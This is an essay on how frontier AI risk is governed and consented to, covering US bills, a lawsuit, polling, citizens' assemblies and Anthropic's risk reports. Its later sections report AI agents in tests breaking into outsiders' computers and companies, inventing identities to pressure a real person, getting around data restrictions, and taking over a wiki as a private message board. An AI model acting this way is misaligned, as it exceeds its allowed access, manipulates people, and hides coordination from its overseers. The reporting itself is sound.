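The United States still has no comparable federal law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws. A fourth proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would go much further.

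| Proposal | Sponsor | What it would add | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | A regulator that can block models, but no binding federal safety standards | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Has one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
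| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar | A ban on superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and a pause in advanced development | Introduced in September, not law |

The MONITOR Act is most like drug approval because a developer would have to wait for permission before releasing a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to act to stop a release, which is closer to how the FDA worked before 1962. This difference matters most when officials are short of staff or unsure, because if they do nothing, the model is blocked under the MONITOR Act but can be released under the FRONTIER Act.

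The SAFE AI Act relies partly on liability. Making developers pay for harm their models do to third parties would encourage care without requiring officials to predict every danger. Liability would work for ordinary accidents, but a company can't pay out more than it owns. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion and the company is worth $1 trillion, the company has no financial reason to care about the other $9 trillion. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start, and several generations of models may be released in that time.

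The ban is based on a capability threshold, so it would forbid superintelligence even if the expected benefits were enormous. Bostrom's calculations would therefore not affect it. Its list of precursor traits is controversial, and the magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. That month, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

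Any bill that hasn't passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but to enact a bill they would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

### Taking the developers to court

Without waiting for Congress to act, Public Citizen, a consumer group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They want to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

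The main law of this kind, the Unfair Competition Law, lets courts order a business to stop a practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. California's courts haven't settled on one test for unfairness to consumers. Under one test, a judge weighs the harm to the victims against the usefulness of what the business does, so a lawsuit may let the companies make the net-benefit argument in court. Under another, the practice must conflict with a policy the legislature has already adopted. Plaintiffs could find that difficult to show too, because SB 53 regulates the development of frontier models without forbidding it.

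The companies can hardly call the danger absurd after warning about it, but they could argue that their warnings are about future systems or the industry as a whole.

The plaintiffs also have to show standing to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had standing only if they lost money or property because of the practice. The state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can qualify if it had to spend resources countering the practice. Even then, a judge may decline to settle a complicated question of economic policy, much as Judge Gillmor thought the argument over the Large Hadron Collider belonged in politics. The case was three weeks old at the start of December, and the court had not yet tested these arguments.

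A victory would be a powerful example of people contesting a risk they hadn't accepted. It would also mean one court had decided for everyone, and its order would bind only five companies, leaving their competitors free to continue.

### Should developers need approval first?

The best argument for prior approval is that fines, lawsuits and recalls come after the harm, so they would be useless if no one survived it. Requiring approval would also ease the collective action problem among developers, since a company loses less by waiting if its rivals have to wait too.

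Anthropic accepts part of this. Its June 2026 proposal for governments says there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. Under one of several options it sets out, an agency could act if a company's own risk assessment or an independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The remedies could include fines and a ban on deploying further models. Unlike Anthropic's own policy, this test does not take benefits into account.

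The proposal also offers ways to restrain the agency. Officials might have to go to court for each remedy, and might not be allowed to act on their own assessment of the risk. The second restriction would be a serious weakness if the company and its evaluator both missed a risk the government had noticed.

A common objection is that regulators can suffer **capture**, meaning that they come to serve the industry they oversee. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own employees. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, although none of its 11 outside advisers had voted to accept the main trial as primary evidence that it worked. Congressional investigators later criticised how closely the agency had worked with the manufacturer.

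The danger of regulatory capture could be greater with AI, because there are only a few frontier developers and they employ many of the people who understand the models. New York will charge large developers for the cost of the office that oversees them, which saves taxpayers money but makes the office depend on the companies for its budget. Anthropic suggests assigning highly rated evaluators to companies at random and paying the evaluators from a common fund. Both measures would help, but they wouldn't be enough if evaluators hoped to work for the companies later. The risk of capture isn't a good reason to prefer self-regulation, though, because a company that regulates itself has complete control over its own oversight.

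Approval can also harm the people it is meant to protect if it stops them from suing. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a medical device barred most state-law claims against its manufacturer. In its proposal, Anthropic says that complying with federal rules shouldn't give developers this kind of immunity.

**Delay** is the objection that most resembles Bostrom's. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary new drug within ten months of accepting the application. An AI model whose developer releases a replacement every few months would be obsolete by then. Officials could reduce the delay, though not eliminate it, by starting with cheap tests, as Mougan and colleagues suggest, and keeping long reviews for models that do something new and dangerous. In the first version of the invented release, a month's wait was worthwhile if it cut the risk by a fiftieth, so the objection is strong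 only if reviewers rarely find anything.

The effect of foreign competition depends on what approval is meant to prevent. An American approval rule could apply to everything sold in the United States, wherever it was made, so American companies wouldn't be at a disadvantage in that market. But the rule wouldn't stop a model that escapes control in another country from killing Americans.

Suppose three companies are in a country that requires approval and three are elsewhere, and each would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe without the requirement. If approval halves the risk from the first three, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 5.9% to 4.4%. If it also makes the foreign companies rush, raising their risk to 1.5% each, the chance returns to 5.9%. Approval might instead slow the foreign companies down, if they mostly copy the leaders. The argument from competition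 therefore depends on a guess about how rivals would react, and it supports an international agreement more than it supports having no rule.

A rule that applies only to releases would also miss internal use. California and New York define deployment as making a model available to a third party, and handle internal use through reports. If officials could block only public releases, a company could still use its most dangerous model internally to help build the next one. The EU code is better in this respect, because its signatories must judge the risk acceptable before they develop, sell or use a model.

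Finally, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A regulator could copy the nuclear commission, which published its safety goals in draft and took comments before adopting them. Or a legislature could set a numerical limit in law, which would make it harder for an agency to change the limit quietly, or to correct it if it was wrong. Either approach would give the public more influence over the limit than it has when a company chooses.

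Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that lawmakers should treat legitimacy as a separate aim from making AI safe. He wants institutions that the public already recognises to set the rules, officials to explain them in terms people can follow, and everyone to be able to challenge decisions before an impartial body. He cites social media as a warning, because it gave billions of people new ways to speak, but many of them still asked why a few companies should control what others could see.

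Meta created an Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions about posts somewhat as a court would. Abiri thinks such bodies can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but can't justify the company having so much power in the first place. The same argument could apply to an AI company's safety board.

Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean the belief that power is rightful. This belief is easier to measure than whether power is actually rightful, but people can believe an authority is rightful when it isn't, as Simmons objected to Weber. A regulator that published clear explanations and held friendly hearings might win the public's trust while approving a model that was far too dangerous.

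His three principles are still a useful check on the current laws. Legislatures passed these laws, but they let companies make the most important decision, how much risk to accept, in frameworks the companies write themselves. Companies must publish these frameworks, but few people could use one to work out how likely they are to die. The laws are weakest on the right to challenge a decision, because neither the state laws nor the EU code gives people outside the company a way to have a release reconsidered before it happens. An approval process with public hearings could provide one, at least for residents of the country that holds them.

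## What the public says when asked

No country has held a referendum on whether to build superintelligence, so the best evidence of what people would agree to comes from surveys. Most of these surveys are American, and they show that a majority of Americans think AI is moving too fast.

In late September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development. Of these, 64% said it was too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% said it was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). NORC recruits its panel by random sampling, so the result is more trustworthy than one from a poll of volunteers.

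Other pollsters got similar answers. In May, 71% said "too fast" in an Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In February, 63% said so in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Pew also offered "not sure" as an answer, which 16% chose, while only 19% said "about right". This suggests some of the people who tell other pollsters the pace is fine don't have a firm opinion.

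### How the question changes the answer

People who think AI is moving too fast may want it to slow down a little or stop altogether, so the wording of a survey question matters a lot. In autumn 2025 the consultancy Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Respondents first read descriptions of the technology and of the dispute over building it. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. The full results are in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

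A year later, the Quinnipiac University Poll offered Americans four options, and only 30% chose to stop (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That month, Bryson Gillette asked registered voters about AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, and most opposed building it (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026).

| Question, in brief | Who answered | Result | Source |
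|---|---|---|---|
| Do you support an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe? | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | 64% support it | Future of Life Institute |
| How should superhuman AI be developed, if at all? | The same people | 64% say never, or only once it is confirmed to be safe | Bryson Gillette |
| Which of four options should US AI companies follow? | US adults, September 2026 | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down | Quinnipiac University Poll |
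| Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 1,000 registered US voters, September 2026 | 58% opposed | Mousicos |

Support probably dropped from 64% to 30% because many people would be content with either a pause or a slowdown. They support a pause if no alternative is mentioned, and choose the slowdown when it is on the list. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Falling concern can't explain the drop, because in Quinnipiac's own polls the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 53% in September 2026.

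Some people also agree with conflicting proposals. In the 2025 survey, 52% of respondents who worked in AI supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. Nearly a quarter of all respondents called human extinction a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. This probably reflects confusion over the double negative more than indifference to extinction.

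Answers to questions about the danger itself vary even more. Quinnipiac found 73% of Americans concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival". A YouGov poll from March 2025, cited by the Future of Life Institute, found 37% concerned that AI could end the human race. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports a text-message survey of 3,543 adults, in which 25% said that AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next 20 years. The surveys differ in country and date, but also in wording, and it is much easier to be concerned about something that could happen than to say there is a risk of it within 20 years.

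Many people want things that conflict. About four in ten Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) in June that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and only 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. Questions that make people choose between such goals are more useful. When Quinnipiac asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% were in favour and 9% against, a majority large enough to hold up if the question were worded quite differently.

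### What chance of catastrophe people would accept

Few pollsters ask how much risk people would accept. The best exception is a 2025 survey of 933 Australians by researchers at the University of Queensland. Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that half of them would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. In Bostrom's simplest model, the 20 years alone would justify a 33% risk of everyone dying. Häggström guessed that the average person would refuse even a 1% risk in return for living to 1,000, and the survey partly supports him.

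The survey also found that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and that a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Under simple assumptions, the ten-year delay would slightly increase the average years of life left to people now alive, but the 50-year delay would reduce them. Suppose these people have 40 years left on average, the catastrophe would kill everyone, and success would add 20 years for everyone who lived to see it. Launching now gives an average of 0.95 × 60 = 57 years. Waiting ten years gives about 58, because only around 8% of people would die before the launch. Waiting 50 years gives about 50, because roughly half would.

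So people who care only about those alive today would still have reason to support the ten-year delay, but not the 50-year one. Some respondents may have been thinking of their grandchildren, which would support Kulveit's complaint that Bostrom left out people's concern for the future. Others may not have believed in the benefits, or may have favored safety without working anything out.

Noetel emphasises another result, that 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. This is hard to turn into a risk threshold. The risk of flying is usually given per flight, but the expert forecasts he compares it with cover the period to 2100, and AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight.

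These answers are good evidence against a developer's claim that people would happily accept a large risk if somebody explained it to them. But even the people who said yes haven't given informed consent, because accepting a stated 1% risk in a questionnaire isn't the same as agreeing to a particular release. Respondents may also know very little about the subject. Minderoo Foundation's *AI attitudes report* (2026) found that only 9% of Australians had heard of their country's AI Safety Institute or National AI Plan. A survey also can't show that a risk is justified, because public support for a release doesn't make it any less likely to kill people.

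### Risks people choose for themselves

The engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from what people do rather than what they say. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits, measured in money. For a similar benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing and hunting, as from involuntary ones, such as the electricity supply. He also found that the accepted risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk from an activity with twice the benefit.

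If Starr's ratio applied to AI, someone willing to take a 1% risk by her own choice would tolerate only a 1 in 100,000 risk from a company that didn't ask her. But his method assumes that people accept the risks they live with, though they may not know about a risk or may have no way to reduce it.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses, to rate 30 activities and technologies, including vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. The participants thought most of the 30 were too dangerous, which undermines Starr's assumption. They accepted more risk from activities that were beneficial or voluntary, but also from those whose risks were familiar, controllable or well understood. Voluntary risks often have these qualities too, so choice alone may matter less than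 Starr thought.

The 76 Oregonians were not a representative sample, and none of them rated superintelligence, but advanced AI has nearly all the qualities that made them stricter about risk. It is new and poorly understood, most people have no control over it, and it could kill a great many people at once. Asking permission would address only part of their objection.

### Who people want in charge

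Most people don't want AI companies to decide. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies, and Noetel reports that only 23% of Australians trust technology companies to ensure AI is safe. Americans in the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey ranked international scientific organisations first, national regulators a close second and the companies fourth.

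*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, in which supporters of both parties agreed that the American public should decide the future of AI, not billionaires in Silicon Valley. That result is unsurprising given the alternative. The poll was for an organisation launched by Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE bill. The two surveys suggest that people want the public to be in charge but would like scientists and officials to do much of the work, an arrangement closer to drug licensing than to a referendum on each model.

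Experts see a similar mismatch between who bears the risk and who controls it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI specialists who was most exposed to AI's dangers and who was most responsible for dealing with them. The specialists named users and the general public as most exposed, and developers and governments as most responsible.

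So far neither developers nor governments have done much to find out what risk the public would accept. For one leading developer, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that the company had ever asked. Levy and Perl say no major jurisdiction has acted to set the kind of public limit they propose, and want public deliberation on it to begin.

### Does a fair procedure make bad news easier to accept?

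In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker ran mock trials and found that people were more satisfied with a verdict if they had controlled how their side presented its evidence, even when they lost. If the same is true of decisions to deploy risky AI, a developer has a practical reason to consult people as well as a moral one.

In a later experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) gave students a scheduling task with a target to meet. Some students could comment before the experimenter set the target, some could comment only after being told it was set, and the rest had no say. Those who commented in time thought the procedure was fairest, followed by those who commented too late to change anything, and then those who couldn't comment. A company could therefore make people feel better about a release by holding hearings that had no chance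 of stopping it.

In a large set of experiments, the political scientist Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) found that people's willingness to accept a decision depended much more on whether they liked the outcome than on how it was made.

Recent experiments on AI mostly concern decisions that AI systems make, not decisions to release them. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked 572 people about ways of setting the European Union's budget. Respondents tended to see decisions by an AI system alone as illegitimate, but they rated the quality of the process and its results about as highly when politicians worked with AI as when politicians decided alone. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people an algorithm's loan decisions. Being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, while human oversight made no detectable difference. This suggests that people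 care more about being able to object than about having a person oversee the decision.

All of these experiments involve tolerable losses, so we can't infer from them whether someone would accept a fairly made decision that might kill her children.

### Citizens who study the question first

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls try to fix the main weakness of ordinary surveys by letting people learn about a subject before they answer. Organisers usually choose members at random, then adjust the selection so the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education.

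- **Two British juries (2019).** Juries of 18 people each spent five days hearing from experts about whether AI systems should be accurate or able to explain themselves. For medical decisions, the jurors preferred accuracy. For decisions about jobs and criminal justice, they thought explanations mattered at least as much. Britain's data protection regulator used the results in its guidance, but it didn't have to.
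- **The People's Panel on AI (2023).** Eleven members of the British public attended talks and questioned experts during the week of the government's AI Safety Summit, and then made recommendations. Nobody in government had to answer them.
- **Belgium's citizens' panel (2024).** Sixty people chosen by lot met over several weekends while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU. They gave the government their views on Europe's AI policy, again only as advice.

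Deliberative polls ask the same questions before and after a discussion to see how opinions change. In Meta's forum with Stanford University, participants became somewhat more positive about AI. They were discussing how chatbots should behave, so the result doesn't show that an informed public would accept a catastrophic risk. The result could also depend on the briefing, since participants who spent a weekend reading about AI takeovers might well become more negative. Whoever writes the briefing therefore has a lot of influence, so the developer shouldn't write it.

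None of these groups considered whether a company may take a risk of killing everyone, and none had the power to stop a company from doing so. In Ireland, a Citizens' Assembly of 99 members recommended liberalising the country's abortion law in 2017, and the following year 66% of voters agreed to change the constitution in a binding referendum. A similar process could work for AI within a single country, with an assembly examining the evidence and the public voting on its conclusion.

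### Measuring "strong public buy-in"

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists five Nobel laureates among the other signatories. The statement is unusual in requiring both safety and permission, but it doesn't define "strong", "public" or "buy-in".

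The institute's own survey offers one possible measure of public buy-in. Bryson Gillette counted people as "bought in" if they wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. By that definition, 16% were bought in, 64% were not, and 16% were ambiguous. But this measures support under current conditions, whereas the ban would end only after scientists had agreed that the technology was safe.

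Of the 64%, a little under half (30% of all respondents) said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. The other 34% would allow it once it was confirmed to be safe. If scientists confirmed this and all of the 34% believed them, support would rise to 50%. Adding everyone in the ambiguous group would bring it to 66%, just short of the two-thirds required by Dong and colleagues' voting rule. Strong buy-in is therefore possible without persuading the firmest opponents, but only if nearly everyone else agrees.

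Campaigners on either side could also choose a convenient measure. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", as quoted in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The survey found that 5% wanted development as quickly as possible. The other 95% include people who were unsure and people who wanted companies to carry on as normal, so the claim is true only if "race" means going as fast as possible.

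A fairer test would fix the question and the required majority before anyone knew the answer. An independent body could then ask it in many countries and again a year or so later, counting "not sure" as a lack of support. It would also have to decide whether a large majority in India could make up for a small one in France. But even a very good survey would reach only a few thousand people per country. If the aim is to get permission, not just to estimate how many people would give it, the last step should probably be a vote.

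### The midterms as permission

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the election of 3 November 2026. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates from both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. But AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to Transformer's post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*.

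In the survey that Gold describes, AI came last among 13 issues voters cared about. People can worry about extinction when a pollster raises it and still vote on the price of food. Campaigners also have little reason to raise it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them.

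Voters who did care had no clear way to vote for or against taking the risk. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Similar shares of both parties' supporters wanted the government to keep AI under human control. A vote for either party therefore can't count as either permitting or refusing a catastrophic risk. The midterms were not very close to the well-informed vote on AI risk that Häggström wants, though they came closer than earlier elections.

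Even a clear result in 2026 would have come from a small share of the people a global catastrophe could kill. If turnout was similar to that of the 2022 US midterms, when about 112 million people voted, voters made up about 1.4% of the world's population.

The election did give its winners the power to make a more specific decision. If the new Congress votes on a bill requiring approval before release, its members will have to take a position on AI risk separately from other issues, and American voters can hold them accountable for it in 2028.

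## What the record of deployment shows

A net-benefit argument depends on a reliable risk estimate, and permission means little if the people giving it are misinformed. By late 2026, outsiders could compare several of Anthropic's estimates with what became known later.

### A survey of 16 people

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from models automating research as very low, mainly because of a survey of its own staff. The key question was whether Claude Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May, points out that the lowest available answer was "<50% chance". The result would have looked the same whether all 16 respondents thought the chance was 40% or 1%.

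Five of the 16 chose a higher answer at first. Anthropic followed up with them individually and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said so. METR also thought the wording might have encouraged reassuring answers, since the introduction described the survey as a main input on "ruling out" the capability. METR had reason to distrust people's impressions of AI because, in a randomised trial it ran in 2025, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer.

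METR concluded that the February report didn't adequately support its rating, and that METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. METR agreed with the rating because of its own tests, and because months of public use had produced no reports of the model automating an important field of research. The rating was probably right, but some of the best evidence for it came after the release that the rating was supposed to help justify.

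METR's other main criticism was that ruling out full automation isn't enough. If AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

### Evidence the public can't see

By autumn there were signs of such a speed-up. METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

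METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the August report it covers. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and although the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. That is less than two, but most readers of the public report would picture a lower number. *Anthropic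 is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy can require a full outside review once the threshold is crossed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and was giving her own opinion. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. So the outside check worked to some extent, but nearly four months passed between the date the August report covered and METR's verdict. At double speed, Anthropic would have made about eight months of progress in that time.

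Outsiders also can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow it down. The public evidence is weaker. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

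Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers go faster. This is a legitimate worry, since faster progress could make everyone less safe. But a company would also want to keep such information from its competitors, and an outsider can't tell which motive decided any particular redaction. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, is one of the two people who normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

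A risk assessment can be published without heavy redaction. Earlier in the year METR assessed the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. In the autumn, by contrast, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

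Keeping evidence from the public is more defensible if someone acting for the public can see it. Drug regulators read manufacturers' trade secrets and can refuse to approve the drug. METR could read the evidence but had no power to refuse anything, and it worried that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full version. That would let people whom American voters can remove from office see the evidence, without necessarily giving it to Anthropic's rivals.

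### Eleven months without the filters

The clearest case of a mistaken estimate concerns biological weapons. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone make them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters didn't run on any conversations on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. The company disclosed this in August 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, many without checks that could have stopped even fairly unsophisticated attackers.

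A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging. The ordinary review process therefore never received these conversations, and Anthropic could learn what they contained only from the raw transcripts. It had a model read every message people sent during the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

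This is good news about those 11 months, but it is weaker evidence about the future. If none of the 50,000 people attempted serious misuse, the true rate among similar people could still be as high as about 1 in 17,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Among 100 million users, that would be about 6,000 people. Most of them would presumably lack the skill to do any harm, but one person with that skill would be enough to cause it.

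Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as low instead of very low. The models hadn't changed, so Anthropic was correcting only its understanding of its safeguards. Its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The argument behind the rating had left out 50,000 people, the kind of flaw Ord and colleagues warned about. While the filters were still off, Anthropic had concluded that its benefits justified its risks.

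The company also said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. It already knew of another one, because in April 2026 an outside tip had led it to a few contractors who had obtained access to models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks that access included Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, with no biological filters. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody stole the model itself or any customer data.

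### People who had agreed to nothing

Contractors at least knew they were working with an AI model. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but nobody told the Australian government until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". New York's 72-hour reporting rule, which takes effect in January, might not have helped, because its reports go to officials in New York.

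Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases, reported on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' computers during safety tests. Testers had deliberately turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and a mistake in an outside contractor's setup had left the models connected to the internet. In a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, a model deliberately given internet access invented human identities and used them to pressure a real person. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

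Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs before reporting its first three cases, or about one case per 47,000 runs. At that rate, a developer that ran 1,000 tests would have only about a 2% chance of seeing one. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that there were no others, and complained that the company hadn't fully answered earlier questions, including whether it had told the people affected. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

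In October, Anthropic described milder behaviour in tests and internal use, including a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website and others getting around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the real-world impact as minimal and reports that the company notified each agency.

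OpenAI was slower in at least one other case. Its agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to collaborate on tasks. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that the company seems to have known about this for many months before it became public.

None of these incidents did much damage, but they make it harder to assume that testing happens before the public is exposed. The owners of the affected systems weren't customers, and avoiding AI wouldn't have protected them. Since a laboratory that studies dangerous pathogens needs permission for its building as well as its products, it seems reasonable to ask the same of a company that tests hacking agents.

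### What people have gained so far

Some of the best evidence that deployment also brings benefits comes from medicine. In Sweden's MASAI trial, more than 100,000 women had mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is usual, or by radiologists using AI. In results published in 2025, radiologists using AI detected 29% more cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read. A 2026 follow-up found slightly fewer cancers appearing between screenings in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), although the difference could be due to chance.

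In a 2025 study by OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health, Robert Korom and colleagues examined 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians whose software checked their decisions with GPT-4o made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Across all of Penda's clinics, the same reduction would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year. Patients of the clinicians who used the software weren't significantly more likely to report feeling better, so the effect on health is less certain than the effect on errors.

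Evidence on productivity is mixed:

- Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support workers and found that an AI assistant increased the number of problems they solved per hour by 15%, with the largest gains among beginners.
- Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers and found average time savings of about 3%, with no measurable effect on earnings.
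- METR thought by early 2026 that AI tools had probably begun to make programmers faster, reversing its 2025 result, but it was struggling to measure this because many programmers no longer wanted to work without them.

Hardly any of these gains needed the riskiest models. The Swedish trial used a system that only reads mammograms. The customer support tool used a version of GPT-3, which dates from 2020, four years before GPT-4o. If every developer had delayed its newest models by a year in 2026, the patients and workers in these studies would have lost nothing.

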